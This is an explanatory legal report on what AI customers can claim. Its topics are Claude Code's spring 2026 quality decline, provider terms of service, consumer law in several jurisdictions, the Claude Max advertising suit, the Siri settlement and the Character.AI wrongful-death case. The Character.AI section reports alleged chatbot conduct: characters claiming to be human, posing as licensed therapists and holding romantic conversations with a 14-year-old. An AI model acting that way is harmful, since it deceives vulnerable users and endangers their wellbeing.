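The people who said in March that Claude Code had become worse were right, weeks before Anthropic agreed. Willison concluded that the complaints had real causes. These were in the harness, the software around the model that assembles its instructions and runs its tools, rather than in the model itself. Critics who said that Anthropic had weakened the model were therefore wrong on a technical point, but the distinction would have made little difference to a subscriber who used the model only through Claude Code.

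Users were also right that their allowances were running out faster. Anthropic believes the bug caused this, because each time the software discarded reasoning, the stored text no longer matched and the model had to process more from scratch. But on 26 March, the day the bug shipped, the company announced that subscribers would use up their five-hour allowances faster on weekday mornings, Pacific time. It expected about 7% of users to hit limits they would not have hit before. A subscriber who ran out early in late March could have been affected by the bug, the announced change or both.

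Laurenzo's dates are harder to reconcile with the postmortem, because her analysis has the decline starting in February and the earliest of Anthropic's three changes came on 4 March. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) observed that the symptoms she reported fit the three causes closely, though the postmortem does not verify everything in her report. The February part of the complaint remains unexplained. The switch to variable reasoning on 9 February might explain it, or the hidden reasoning might have distorted her measurements, as Cherny suggested. One Hacker News user got the old performance back by raising the effort and turning variable reasoning off, which used tokens (the units of text in which Anthropic measures usage) about 40% faster. But the commenter who claimed to have written the report had seen the decline with those same settings.

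Some of the figures that circulated were poor evidence. On 12 April BridgeMind, which runs a test of how often models make things up, announced that Opus 4.6's accuracy had fallen from 83.3% to 68.3%. Paul Calcraft, an outside researcher, pointed out that the earlier run used six tasks and the later one thirty. On the six tasks common to both, the score fell from 87.6% to 85.4%, which could easily be chance. Nolan also cited the security company Veracode, which found that Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of coding tasks, against 51% for the older Opus 4.1. Because this compares two different models, it has little bearing on whether Claude Code got worse in March. Kennedy's team measured a 47% fall in code quality by tracking defects, security issues and completed tasks. This does compare results over time, but only for one firm's work.

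Nobody has established that Anthropic secretly reduced quality to save computing power. It had a motive to do so. The company told Fortune that demand had stretched its infrastructure, and it was already rationing use at peak hours. One commenter quoted by InfoQ suspected that the real aim of clearing idle sessions was to cut costs, and the postmortem mentions both the expense and the delay of resuming them. But the bug made the model reprocess text it could otherwise have reused, which makes it an unlikely way to save computing power.

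The lower reasoning default is different because Anthropic chose it knowing that it would reduce quality somewhat, and told users about it. The company's statement that it never intentionally degrades its models is true of the models themselves, but it is a less complete answer for someone who bought Claude Code in February and was using it with less reasoning in March.

### What the criticism obtained

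Anthropic credited the repairs to users who had sent reports from inside the product or posted specific examples that its engineers could reproduce. As Hirschman's account of exit would suggest, the company could not have learned from cancellations alone that the trouble began when users returned after a break.

The company also promised that more of its staff would use the public version of Claude Code, that it would run a broad set of evaluations on every change to the system prompt, and that it would gradually release changes that might reduce intelligence. A new account on X would explain product decisions. These measures are sensible, but customers cannot enforce them. Some complaints also continued after the postmortem. InfoQ reported that users objected to Claude Code handing tasks to Haiku, a cheaper model, more often than they expected. Another user maintained that the instructions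 to be brief were still in the system prompt after Anthropic said it had removed them.

As redress, Anthropic reset every subscriber's usage limits on 23 April. A reset restores whatever part of the current allowance a subscriber has used. The longest limit runs for a week, so a reset is worth at most about a week's subscription, or $23 on a $100-a-month plan. A subscriber who had used Claude Code heavily that week might have got most of that. Someone who had given up on it in frustration got almost nothing, and someone who had cancelled got nothing.

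### What the terms promised

*Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026), which Birhane co-wrote, examined the terms of six services: Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Le Chat and DeepSeek. It covered 21 documents as they stood on 6 November 2025. Two people answered the same 59 questions about each service, and an adjudicator with experience of legal terms helped them settle their 86 disagreements.

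None of the six services specified the features a customer would get or gave any assurance about performance, stability or accuracy. Paying customers got the same terms as free users. The providers gave 30 days' notice of changes to the terms, but all reserved the right to change the service itself without notice.

All six providers also disclaimed warranties, the legal term for promises about quality. All except Google said they supply the service "as is". In American law, those words generally remove the promises of quality that a court might otherwise read into a sale. Proving that Claude Code's output got worse would therefore not by itself prove that Anthropic broke a promise.

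Anthropic's right to change the service fairly clearly covers the lower default effort, which was a product decision. It fits the bug less well, because nobody at Anthropic decided to discard the model's reasoning on every turn. But the terms also disclaim any promise that the service will be free of errors.

Anthropic's 2025 consumer terms also capped its liability at $100 or the customer's payments over the previous six months, whichever was greater. OpenAI's US terms of December 2024 set the cap the same way, but counted twelve months of payments. For a Claude subscriber paying $100 a month, Anthropic's cap would be $600, far more than any partial refund for the spring of 2026. But a freelance programmer on that plan who spent 40 hours repairing bad code, at $50 an hour, would lose $2,000, which is over the cap. Such terms usually also exclude indirect losses like lost profits.

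Pandit and colleagues argue that either these services cannot reach a good standard or the providers are using disclaimers to avoid their duties under EU law. A less damning possibility is that a provider may supply good answers most of the time but be unable to guarantee any particular one. That would justify refusing to promise that every answer is accurate, but it does not explain why a company charging $100 a month cannot list what the customer is paying for.

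EU law also limits standard terms. Under the Unfair Contract Terms Directive of 1993, a standard term is unfair if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance to the consumer's detriment. An annex lists terms that may be unfair, including clauses that let a seller alter a service without a valid reason and clauses that exclude the consumer's rights when the seller performs inadequately. Pandit and colleagues think AI providers' terms match both descriptions and call the terms potentially unfair. Courts are not bound by this view, and Anthropic could reply that ending long waits was a valid reason to lower the default.

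### Quality rights that the terms cannot remove

EU Directive 2019/770, on digital content and services, gives consumers rights that a company cannot exclude in its terms. The service must match the contract and have the qualities and performance that are normal for its type and that a consumer can reasonably expect, given the company's public statements. For a subscription, this applies for as long as it lasts. A company can supply something below the normal standard only if it tells the consumer exactly what is missing and the consumer separately and expressly accepts that, so ticking a box under 21 pages of terms would not be enough.

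If a subscriber claims that an ongoing service fell short, the company has to prove that the service did not. This helps subscribers a good deal, because they see little of what happens on the company's servers and may have few records. The commenter who claimed to have written the GitHub report warned that Claude Code deletes session logs after 20 days by default, so most people had only their memories for comparison.

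The standard itself is less helpful, because it refers to what is normal for coding agents and reasonable to expect, and Claude Code's earlier performance is only one guide to that. On medium effort, it may still have been as good as its competitors. The case based on the bug is much stronger, since no buyer would expect a coding agent to keep discarding the reasons for its own edits.

For the lower default, the directive's rules on modifications matter more. A company may change a service during the contract if the contract gives a valid reason, the change costs the consumer nothing extra and the company explains it clearly. If the change harms the consumer's use of the service in more than a minor way, she can end the contract free of charge within 30 days, unless the company lets her keep the unmodified service at no additional cost. Anthropic would say it did this by letting users switch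 back to high effort. A subscriber could answer that switching back had an additional cost because high effort uses up the allowance faster, though it had used the allowance at least as fast in February.

A consumer who proves a defect must usually let the company fix the service before she can claim money back. The company must do so free of charge, within a reasonable time and without significant inconvenience to her. She can claim a price reduction if it fails to do this, or immediately if the defect is serious enough. The reduction must be proportionate to the lost value and covers the period in which the service was defective. Anthropic fixed the bug 15 days after shipping it and could argue that it had provided the primary legal remedy. The subscriber would reply that the fix did not compensate her for the two weeks she had already paid for.

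In the United Kingdom, much depends on whether a judge classifies Claude Code as digital content or a service under the Consumer Rights Act 2015. Digital content must be of satisfactory quality, judged by what a reasonable person would expect given the description and price, however careful the seller was. A service only has to be performed with reasonable care and skill, so the reviews and tests that failed to catch the bug would count in Anthropic's favour only under the rule for services. Claude Code has features of both, since the customer installs a program and the model runs on Anthropic's servers. Under either rule, the consumer can get a price reduction if the company does not fix the problem, and the company cannot exclude this right in its contract.

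Under India's Consumer Protection Act 2019, a "deficiency" in a service includes any fault or imperfection. Kumar, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Consumer Rights in India*, think this is broad enough for AI, and give the examples of a chatbot that misstates a refund policy and a coding agent that wipes a database. The Act does not cover free services, so only paying users could complain about Claude Code. They would do better to ask for their fees back as compensation for a deficient service than to rely on the Act's product-liability rules, which exclude purely economic loss. Kumar and colleagues had seen no consumer case about AI in the Indian courts, so all this is untested.

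Many of Claude Code's angriest users would fall outside these laws because they use it for work, and they would usually have only their contract to rely on. The EU directive protects people who act outside their trade or profession, the British Act protects those who act wholly or mainly outside it, and the Indian Act excludes services bought for a commercial purpose. One of California's main consumer statutes has a similar rule. In a separate dispute over the advertising of Claude Max, a judge found in November 2026 that one plaintiff had not given enough detail to show personal use, according to Justia's *ORDER on Motion to Dismiss*.

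### A claim worth about $14

Suppose a subscriber pays $100 a month for Claude Max and uses it for a hobby, so that she counts as a consumer, and her country's law entitles her to a price reduction. At least one fault was present for the 37 days from 4 March to 10 April, and the length limit added four more days in April. She paid about $137 for those 41 days, counting 30 days to the month. If the faults took away a tenth of the product's value, the reduction is $13.67. If her plan stayed on medium effort until 16 April, the period grows to 47 days and the reduction to about $16.

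The tenth is a guess. The evidence gives a wide range, from the 3% drop in one of Anthropic's evaluations to the 47% that Kennedy's team measured, and neither figure directly measures lost value. A decline that barely lowers a test score can ruin a long task, and an agent that writes worse code can still be worth having.

| Monthly price | Paid for 41 days | 3% reduction | 10% reduction | 47% reduction |
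|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | $27.33 | $0.82 | $2.73 | $12.85 |
| $100 | $136.67 | $4.10 | $13.67 | $64.23 |
| $200 | $273.33 | $8.20 | $27.33 | $128.47 |

Filing a claim of this size in a California small-claims court costs $30. The subscriber gets the fee back if she wins, but she isn't compensated for the afternoon she spends on the case. Because of the postmortem, she wouldn't have to prove that the faults existed. She would still have to show that they affected her, for example because she had left the effort on medium or often returned to idle sessions, and then persuade a judge to accept a percentage for her loss. India charges no fee for small consumer complaints, but the other obstacles remain. Almost nobody would sue for $14, and the reset of 23 April may have been worth more than that to a heavy user.

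If 100,000 subscribers each had a valid claim for $14, Anthropic would be keeping about $1.4 million because no single customer had reason to pursue their share. In the EU, approved consumer associations such as the one that sued Aesthetify can seek refunds for a whole group, but American subscribers would need a class action.

### The proposed class action

Drecksler (2026), in *Anthropic faces a class action over charging Claude Pro and Max subscribers*, reported in August that one subscriber, Isabelo Pascual, had filed such a suit in the federal court for the Northern District of California. He alleges that Anthropic kept collecting full fees while subscribers got less than they had paid for, and his complaint relies on problems the company acknowledged. It covers people who bought Pro or Max directly from Anthropic between 4 March and 6 May. The company raised its limits and dropped the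 peak-hour rule on 6 May, but according to the complaint it refunded nobody for the earlier weeks.

Those dates span 63 days, for which a $100-a-month subscriber paid $210. The period is longer than the 41 days of faults because Pascual also objects to the peak-hour rule. Including the rule makes the claim bigger and probably harder to win. Anthropic has a better defence on the rule, which it announced publicly the day it took effect, than on the bug, which it did not disclose until four weeks after shipping it. Pascual's lawyers will also have to show that the subscribers' claims have enough in common for one lawsuit. Some subscribers never hit a limit or resumed an idle session, and some had set the effort to high themselves. The lawyers could avoid part of this problem by arguing that everyone paid for a better product than Anthropic supplied, but the terms promise no particular standard.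 Drecksler's brief report does not name the causes of action, and Pascual's claims were still allegations in August.

Perplexity, which sells an AI search service, faces a similar accusation. Law360's *Perplexity AI Limits Research Tool's Functions, Users Claim* reports that two users have filed a proposed class action claiming that the company drew customers into fixed-term contracts and then, without notice, sharply cut what they could use partway through the term. A fixed term strengthens such a complaint because a customer who has paid in advance cannot limit her loss by leaving. One Hacker News user who wrote about Claude Code had bought a year of the Pro plan and said it worked very well for two weeks.

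## Advertising claims taken to court: Claude Max and Siri

When Claude Code got worse, subscribers struggled to say what Anthropic owed them, because its terms set no standard of quality. Customers have a better case if they can point to a specific untrue advertisement. Plaintiffs in two American class actions make this argument. In *Kahn v. Anthropic*, Claude Max subscribers say they got far less usage than Anthropic advertised, and in November 2026 a judge let their main claims proceed. In *Landsheft v. Apple*, iPhone buyers sued over features of Siri, Apple's voice assistant, that Apple had advertised but not finished. Apple agreed to pay $250 million without admitting wrongdoing.

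### Why a promise is easier to sue over than performance

A customer who sues over poor performance has to show how good the product should have been, and people can reasonably disagree about that for a coding agent. An advertisement can settle the question. If a company advertises five times as much of something, a court can compare that figure with what customers received. The advertisement is also public, while most evidence of performance is on the company's servers.

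The company's terms also protect it less in false advertising cases. An advertisement can still be false even if the terms say the product is sold "as is." Under California's Consumers Legal Remedies Act (CLRA), consumers cannot waive the rights the statute gives them. A company can still avoid misleading people by qualifying its claim in a place where buyers will see the qualification.

Loss is also easier to prove in a false advertising claim. During a bad month of Claude Code, one subscriber lost a week's work and another lost nothing. But buyers of a falsely advertised product all suffer the same kind of loss, which is the difference between what they paid and what they would have paid if they had known the truth. In *Kwikset v. Superior Court* (2011), the California Supreme Court let people sue over locks wrongly labelled "Made in U.S.A.", even though the locks worked. These claims suit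 class actions because the buyers all saw much the same wording and the loss per item may be roughly equal.

None of this helps a customer who can quote only sales talk. A prediction that turns out wrong is also not necessarily a false statement, which matters for Siri. One awkward result is that a company faces more legal risk if it gives customers a number than if it tells them nothing. Anthropic would probably have been safer advertising "much more usage", though that would have told buyers less.

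### The reasonable consumer test

Customers who sue over advertising in California usually rely on three statutes. The Consumers Legal Remedies Act (CLRA) bans a list of deceptive practices in sales to consumers and lets consumers claim damages. The Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the False Advertising Law covers untrue or misleading advertisements. Under these last two laws, a private claimant can obtain restitution or an injunction but not damages. Public officials can also enforce laws of this kind, and nine states have sued OpenAI, partly over its claims about safety.

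Courts apply the reasonable consumer test to claims of deception under all three statutes. Magistrate Judge Alex Tse's order in Kahn's case, published by Justia, explains that the claimant must show that the advertisement could mislead a significant share of ordinary buyers, or of the buyers it targeted, acting reasonably.

An advertisement can fail the test even if the company didn't mean to deceive anyone, and even a literally true one can fail if it leaves a false impression. But the claim fails if only the claimant and a few others misread the advertisement. If a company aims an advertisement at a particular group, the court asks how reasonable members of that group would understand it. Anthropic could argue that programmers know more about usage limits than most people.

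Two of the decisions that Tse cited concern wording similar to Anthropic's. In *Bodenburg v. Apple* (2025), a customer paid for 200 gigabytes of online storage and expected Apple to add it to the 5 gigabytes that everyone gets free. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held that a reasonable consumer would not have read the offer that way. *Whiteside v. Kimberly Clark* (2024) concerned "plant-based" baby wipes that contained synthetic ingredients. The same court allowed the claim over the unqualified label to proceed but rejected the claim over packs on which an asterisk led to the words "70%+ by weight" on the front.

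Judges rarely dismiss a case for failing this test, because whether an advertisement deceives people is usually a question of fact. As Tse noted, *Whiteside* allows dismissal only if the advertisement itself makes it impossible to prove that a reasonable consumer is likely to be deceived.

### "5x or 20x more usage"

In 2026 an individual could subscribe to Claude Pro for $17 to $20 a month, or to one of two Max plans for $100 or $200 a month. The plans differed mainly in how much the subscriber could use Claude. Anthropic advertised the Max plans as giving "5x or 20x more usage than Pro".

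Karl Kahn of Washington, D.C., bought all three plans in turn, moving from Pro to the $100 plan in January 2026 and to the $200 plan on 21 April. He sued on 14 June, and a second subscriber, Solomon Smith, is now also a plaintiff. Kahn's lawyers described the purchase screen by screen in *Complaint for Damages, Restitution, and Equitable Relief* (Vaca, Daffan, Conn et al., 2026). A customer who chose Max saw the multiples again, this time with a "Save 50%" label on the $200 plan. The label fits the advertised multiples, since twenty times Pro's usage for $200 costs half as much per unit as five times for $100.

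Subscribers face two limits, one on each five-hour session and one on each week. Max subscribers get five or twenty times as much as Pro subscribers within a session, but their weekly limits are higher than Pro's by a smaller multiple. Anthropic announced the weekly limits by email in July 2025. It said most subscribers could expect 40 to 80 hours of work a week from a model called Sonnet 4 on Pro, 140 to 280 on the $100 plan and 240 to 480 on the $200 plan. Some of these figures exceed the 168 hours in a week because a subscriber can run several copies of Claude Code at once. Vaca and colleagues point out that subscribers received only the email about their own plan, so they could not compare the figures.

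Together, the emails imply that the Max plans gave 3.5 and 6 times Pro's weekly usage. If one unit is a Pro subscriber's usage, the prices work out as follows.

| Plan | Monthly price | Advertised units | Advertised price per unit | Weekly units, by the plaintiffs' figures | Price per weekly unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pro | $20 | 1 | $20.00 | 1 | $20.00 |
| Max 5x | $100 | 5 | $20.00 | 3.5 | $28.57 |
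| Max 20x | $200 | 20 | $10.00 | 6 | $33.33 |

On these figures, the plan that Anthropic advertised as a 50% saving was the most expensive of the three per unit. A subscriber who moved from the $100 plan to the $200 plan paid another $100 for 2.5 extra units, or $40 each.

Kahn also found that fully using a single session could consume 15% of his weekly allowance on the $200 plan, so he could fill fewer than seven sessions a week. If the plaintiffs' multiple of six applied to his account, a Pro subscriber could have filled about 22 of the much smaller Pro sessions. Some people who upgraded were surprised to run out earlier in the week than before.

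The plaintiffs' figures have weaknesses. They come from estimates that Anthropic gave for one model in July 2025, a little over five months before Kahn bought a Max plan, and Anthropic raised its limits in May 2026. For Opus 4, a more powerful model, the company gave no estimate for Pro subscribers. It estimated 15 to 35 hours a week on the $100 Max plan and 24 to 40 on the $200 plan, so subscribers who paid twice as much could expect between 1.1 and 1.6 times as many hours.

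The shortfall in usage is also an imperfect measure of what a subscriber lost. Someone who works in short bursts and never reaches the weekly limit gets the full benefit of the larger sessions. A heavy user's loss on the $200 plan depends on the price assigned to each unit of usage. At Pro's rate of $20, the six units she received are worth $120, so she overpaid by $80 a month. At the advertised rate of $10, the 14 missing units are worth $140. On the $100 plan, both methods give a loss of $30 a month. Even that is more than twice what the same subscriber might claim for all of Claude Code's problems that spring, and she could claim it for every month she paid.

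### Anthropic's defence

Anthropic asked Tse to dismiss every claim. It argued that its plans' terms clearly referred to additional usage per session and would not have misled a reasonable consumer, the legal news service Mealey's reported in *Anthropic* (2026). Later in September, the company argued that subscribers were ignoring what it had actually promised, Law360 reported in *Anthropic Says It 'Never Promised' Fixed Claude Usage Rates*.

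This point had some merit. The website did disclose both limits, and on one of the main sales pages an asterisk followed the words "more usage". A note at the foot of the pages that Vaca and colleagues reproduced said that usage limits applied. Customers could follow links from there to a help page about the Max plans, but they could also subscribe without seeing it.

Tse was not persuaded. He wrote that the disclosure about sessions was "two hyperlinks away from the primary sales pages", according to *Anthropic must face Claude Max ad claims, report says* (Constantin, 2026). Because subscribers pay by the month, he thought they could reasonably expect five or twenty times as much usage per month. With the baby wipes, by contrast, anyone who looked for the asterisk's meaning found the percentage on the front of the pack. A buyer who reads that limits apply learns that her usage is finite,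 but not that a plan with twenty times the usage per session has only about six times the usage per week.

The dates in the complaint suggest an innocent explanation for the wording. Anthropic launched the Max plans in April 2025, about three months before it announced weekly limits. The advertised multiples may have been roughly accurate over a month at first, and become misleading only when the company added this second limit without changing the wording. That would make deliberate deception less likely, but the reasonable consumer test does not require deception to be deliberate. Anthropic would also have to explain why it kept the wording for almost a year while customers complained publicly that the $200 plan gave them much less than they had expected.

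### Which claims survived

Tse's order of 6 November 2026 allowed some claims and dismissed others.

| Claim | Outcome | What it could bring |
|---|---|---|
| CLRA (Smith) | Survived | Damages, restitution, an injunction |
| CLRA (Kahn) | Fell | Damages, restitution, an injunction |
| Negligent misrepresentation | Survived | Damages |
| Breach of contract | Survived | Damages |
| Unfair Competition Law | Fell | Restitution, an injunction |
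| False Advertising Law | Fell | Restitution, an injunction |

Kahn's CLRA claim failed because, unlike Smith, he had not given enough detail to show that he used Claude for personal purposes. Tse rejected Anthropic's argument that a Claude subscription is neither a "good" nor a "service" under the CLRA. That ruling could help other AI customers, because judges have disagreed about whether the statute covers software.

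The claims under the other two statutes may have failed because of a rule that applies in federal court. Restitution and injunctions are equitable remedies, which judges traditionally grant only when damages would be inadequate. Since *Sonner v. Premier Nutrition* (2020), federal courts in the Ninth Circuit have applied that condition to claims for restitution under California's consumer statutes. Subscribers who can claim damages for overpaying will find it hard to show that damages are inadequate.

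Constantin reported that Tse also rejected a claim that Anthropic had acted unfairly by tightening usage limits during billing periods. This is a bad sign for subscribers who object to a mid-month change but have no specific advertisement to quote. The plaintiffs may still amend the claims he dismissed.

The contract claim is perhaps the most surprising one to survive, because Anthropic's terms promise little about quality. But the plaintiffs relied on a number that Anthropic displayed on the page where they chose and paid for a plan. A customer can argue much more easily that such a number was part of the bargain than that the company implicitly agreed to keep Claude Code as good as it was in February.

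In the order, Tse decided only whether the plaintiffs' claims were plausible. He assumed that the facts they alleged were true, as he had to at this stage. He did not find that the multiples of 3.5 and 6 were accurate, or that Anthropic had misled anyone. In discovery the plaintiffs can ask for the actual weekly limits and for the number of subscribers who reached them. Both sides could also commission surveys of how buyers understand the advertisement.

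Kahn and Smith will then have to persuade Tse to certify a class. They can argue that every buyer saw the same multiples. But the CLRA would not protect the many people who buy Claude Max for work, so the lawyers may need to rely on contract and negligent misrepresentation claims for those subscribers.

Anthropic's terms make a class action easier to bring. According to the complaint, customers agree to sue in the courts of San Francisco, whereas many American companies require customers to take disputes to private arbitration one at a time. A class action can generally go to federal court if it has at least 100 members, more than $5 million is at stake in total, and at least one member is from a different state than the defendant. No subscriber needs an individual claim of $75,000.

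Anthropic renamed the Max plans about a week before the order. Whether the lawsuit had anything to do with this is unclear.

### Siri features that Apple had not finished

Apple presented a more capable Siri at its developer conference in June 2024, as part of a set of AI features called Apple Intelligence. According to AppleInsider, the plan was for Siri to act inside apps and use context. In one commercial, the actor Bella Ramsey asked Siri for the name of someone from a meeting months earlier, and Siri found it. The iPhone 16 went on sale that September without these abilities. In March 2025 Apple announced a delay and withdrew its advertisements, which had run for several months, according to a MacRumors report quoted in *Delayed Siri Features Settlement* (Tsai, 2026).

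Some of the harshest criticism came from people who usually liked Apple. John Gruber, who had blogged sympathetically about the company for two decades, argued that it had told customers an untrue story.

The claim against Apple was harder to make than Kahn's in one respect. Anthropic had advertised a quantity of something it was already selling, whereas Apple could say it had only described a future feature. A company that honestly and reasonably expects to deliver a feature does not deceive people merely by being late. Apple argued that it had already delivered nearly two dozen Apple Intelligence features and had made clear from the outset that they would arrive over time, according to *Apple Reaches $250M Deal Over Claims It Overhyped IPhone AI* (Berg, 2026). The plaintiffs alleged in their complaint that Apple had "promoted AI capabilities that did not exist at the time", as quoted in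 9to5Mac's *iPhone users could get up to $95 per device*.

### The advertising industry's finding

American advertisers regulate themselves outside the courts, mainly through the National Advertising Division (NAD), part of the non-profit BBB National Programs. Competitors bring many of its cases, and its staff also monitor advertisements. The advertiser must supply evidence for its claims, and the NAD then recommends that it keep, change or drop them. The NAD cannot fine a company or order refunds. If a company refuses to take part or to follow a recommendation, the NAD can refer the matter to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer-protection agency.

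The NAD examined Apple's website on its own initiative and published its finding in April 2025. Apple had put the words "Available Now" above a list of Apple Intelligence features. The NAD found that this suggested buyers would get all of them when the iPhone 16 launched. Apple had released some in stages between October 2024 and March 2025, and the new Siri features were still missing. Apple had explained the timing in footnotes and small print, but the NAD thought they were not clear enough or close enough to the claim. Tse later made much the same objection to Anthropic's help page.

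The words "Available Now" also weakened Apple's argument that it had only described its plans, because they refer to the present. The NAD recommended that Apple change or drop the claim. Apple disagreed with the NAD about the features it had since released but said it would follow the recommendation. It also told the NAD that it had permanently stopped using the Siri commercial.

The NAD gave a reasoned decision within weeks of the delay, long before any court could have. But Apple had already withdrawn its most prominent advertisements, and buyers received no money from the decision.

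### From lawsuit to settlement

Peter Landsheft filed his suit on 19 March 2025, less than two weeks after Apple announced the delay. The court combined seven similar suits with his. The joint complaint brought claims under the consumer statutes of California and 37 other states, along with claims such as fraud, negligent misrepresentation and breach of contract. Apple moved to dismiss the whole complaint in September, arguing among other things that the plaintiffs had not identified any misstatement they had relied on. The *Class Action Settlement Agreement and Release* (2026) describes the arguments on that motion but mentions no ruling. The two sides had three sessions with a retired judge as mediator and signed the agreement on 5 May 2026.

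Both sides had reasons to avoid a trial. According to Berg, the plaintiffs' lawyers told the court that claims about AI were novel and that the law on reliance and damages for such products was unsettled. Apple said it wanted to "stay focused on doing what we do best". It could also afford to settle. Fortune (2025) put Apple's profit since September 2014 at $705 billion, or nearly $190 million a day.

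### How the settlement pays

The settlement covers US residents who bought an iPhone 15 Pro, an iPhone 15 Pro Max or any iPhone 16 model in the United States between 10 June 2024 and 29 March 2025, other than for resale. To be paid, buyers have to file a claim by 21 December 2026 and confirm, though not under penalty of perjury, that they expected a Siri Apple Intelligence feature and did not receive it.

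Payments start at $25 per device. If few people claim, payments rise to a maximum of $95, and if too many claim, everyone's payment shrinks in proportion. Apple gets nothing back. If money remains after everyone has received $95, the two sides must discuss how to distribute it. If further payments to buyers are impractical, the money will go to another recipient that the court approves.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that about 37 million devices are eligible. Splitting $250 million equally among them would pay $6.76 per device, so the settlement can pay $25 only because most owners will not claim. Before any deductions, the fund could pay $25 each for at most 10 million devices, or $95 each for about 2.6 million.

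Fees and costs reduce these amounts. TidBITS's *Apple Settles “More Personalized” Siri Delay Lawsuit for $250 Million* (2026) lists up to $70 million for lawyers' fees, up to $600,000 for their expenses, about $5.4 million for notices and administration, and $130,000 for the named plaintiffs. That would leave just under $174 million for buyers. How much each buyer gets depends on how many file claims.

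| Share of devices claimed | Devices | Payment per device |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1.1 million | $95, with about $68 million left over |
| 7.7% | 2.8 million | $61 |
| 9% | 3.3 million | $52 |
| 19% | 7 million | $25 |
| 100% | 37 million | $4.70 |

TidBITS cites an FTC study that found median claim rates of 3% when buyers were notified of a settlement by email and 9% when they were sent a packet by post. Fortune reported that, according to court documents, 3% to 5% of eligible consumers were expected to file claims in an earlier settlement over Siri and privacy. *What is the Apple Siri settlement?* (Lake, 2026) reports that the lawyers in Landsheft's case told the court in November 2026 that buyers would probably get at least $61.06 per device, based on early claims.

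The plaintiffs' experts also estimated that each buyer overpaid by that sum. Nobody has tested the estimate in court, but if it is right, buyers overpaid by about $2.26 billion in total and Apple is paying 11% of that. Buyers who claim may be fully compensated, but only because there will probably be no claim for more than nine in ten eligible devices. Buyers who neither claim nor opt out receive no money and lose the right to sue Apple over the matter. To keep that right, a buyer has to opt out in writing, also by 21 December.

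### Approval is still preliminary

A class settlement can bind millions of people who never negotiated it, so a judge has to approve it. Judge Noël Wise of the US District Court for the Northern District of California preliminarily approved the Siri settlement on 17 July 2026 in the *Order Granting Preliminary Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026). Five of the people who had sued Apple opposed the settlement because they said it treated claims of very different value the same. Wise disagreed, finding that the Siri features had the same underlying value on every eligible device.

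She first set the final hearing for September 2027. The court later moved it up to February, according to PhoneArena's *You might receive your share of Apple's $250M settlement earlier than expected*, and Lake gives the date as 24 February 2027. Buyers will be paid only if Wise grants final approval, and an appeal would delay payment. Apple may withdraw if opt-outs exceed a confidential threshold. If the settlement collapses, the case returns to where it stood before the deal.

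### What buyers gained and what nobody decided

By the end of April 2025, Apple had announced the delay, withdrawn its advertisements and agreed to change its website, but none of this compensated people who had already bought a phone. The settlement would require Apple only to pay them money. The plaintiffs' lawyers also presented free future software updates as a benefit, but the agreement does not oblige Apple to provide them. It contains only a statement, in its background section, that Apple "anticipates" delivering more Siri features at no additional cost.

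Tsai thought $25 was little consolation for someone who had spent $800 or more on a phone because of features that never came, but he was not sure what would be better. Returning an iPhone after several months does little for an owner who no longer has her old one. Manton Reece, another blogger he quotes, complained that class actions against technology companies are now mostly about lawyers taking a share of the money. Wise will decide the fee at the final hearing, and the lawyers have said they will ask for no more than 28% of the fund. That is a lot of money, but hardly any buyer could afford to hire a lawyer to recover $61.

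No court has decided whether Apple's advertisements misled reasonable consumers. Under the settlement, neither side may suggest that Apple broke the law, and the plaintiffs must describe its conduct as allegations. Another company that wants to advertise an unfinished AI feature therefore knows what Apple agreed to pay, but has no ruling on how close to finished the feature must be. A court may still rule on Apple's conduct, because investors have sued separately, alleging that the company misled them about when the new Siri would be ready. The settlement does not cover their claims.

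## Deaths linked to Character.AI: product liability, settlement and bankruptcy

In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, who had spent months talking to chatbots on the company's app, Character.AI. A judge let most of her claims proceed in May 2025, and the case settled in early 2026 without a trial. Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 and may be unable to pay other people's valid claims in full.

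### What Garcia alleged

No court has tested Garcia's account. Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida summarised it in her *Order* (2025), but at that stage of the case she had to assume it was true.

Character.AI lets people chat with chatbots, called "characters", that imitate fictional people, celebrities or professionals such as teachers. Setzer began using it in April 2023 and later paid $9.99 a month for the premium version. He talked mainly to characters from the television series *Game of Thrones*, and Garcia alleged that some of these conversations were romantic and sexual. She said he was addicted to the app within a couple of months. He spent more time alone and left his school basketball team. A therapist who did not know about the app diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder, and thought social media was the cause. His parents took his phone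 away in February 2024. Five days later he found it, exchanged a few messages with one of the characters, and died by suicide.

Garcia blamed the company's design of the app. The characters wrote hesitations like "Uhm", showed the dots that suggest someone is typing, and often insisted that they were real people. Some presented themselves as licensed therapists. The app did not verify users' ages or let them exclude indecent content, and until August 2024 it was rated suitable for children of 12.

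### Why it matters whether an app is a product

Under strict product liability in Florida, a claimant has to prove that a defect in the product caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. If Character.AI were only a service, Garcia would have had to rely mainly on negligence.

A product has a design defect if the maker built it as planned but the plan was unreasonably dangerous. Florida courts ask mainly whether the product was more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. Many other states ask whether the maker could have used a safer design at reasonable cost. A parent might not expect an app rated for 12-year-olds to offer a romantic partner that claims to be human. A safer design might have dropped the pretence whenever a user mentioned suicide.

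Failure to warn is a separate defect. It covers products that may be acceptable in themselves but carry a risk that the maker knew or should have known about and did not disclose.

Causation would probably have been the hardest part of Garcia's case. She would have had to show that her son would have lived if the app had been designed differently or if she had received a proper warning. The company could have pointed to his diagnoses and to other influences in his life. In Florida, a failure-to-warn claim also fails if the claimant ignored a warning or already knew the risk. Garcia alleged that she would have kept her son off the app if she had known its dangers. The defence objected that she had not alleged any habit of reading warnings or monitoring his devices, but Conway knew of no authority that required this. At trial, the fact that Garcia had confiscated her son's phone would have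 been some evidence that she acted when she saw a problem.

### Design or conversation

Courts generally do not treat words and ideas as products. For example, judges have rejected product-liability claims that blamed violence on video games and the role-playing game Dungeons & Dragons. Courts disagree about whether social media platforms are products. In a 2022 case, however, a Florida trial court held that the ride-hailing app Lyft was a product. A man hit by a Lyft driver claimed that the app had distracted the driver, so his complaint was about how the app worked rather than any idea it expressed.

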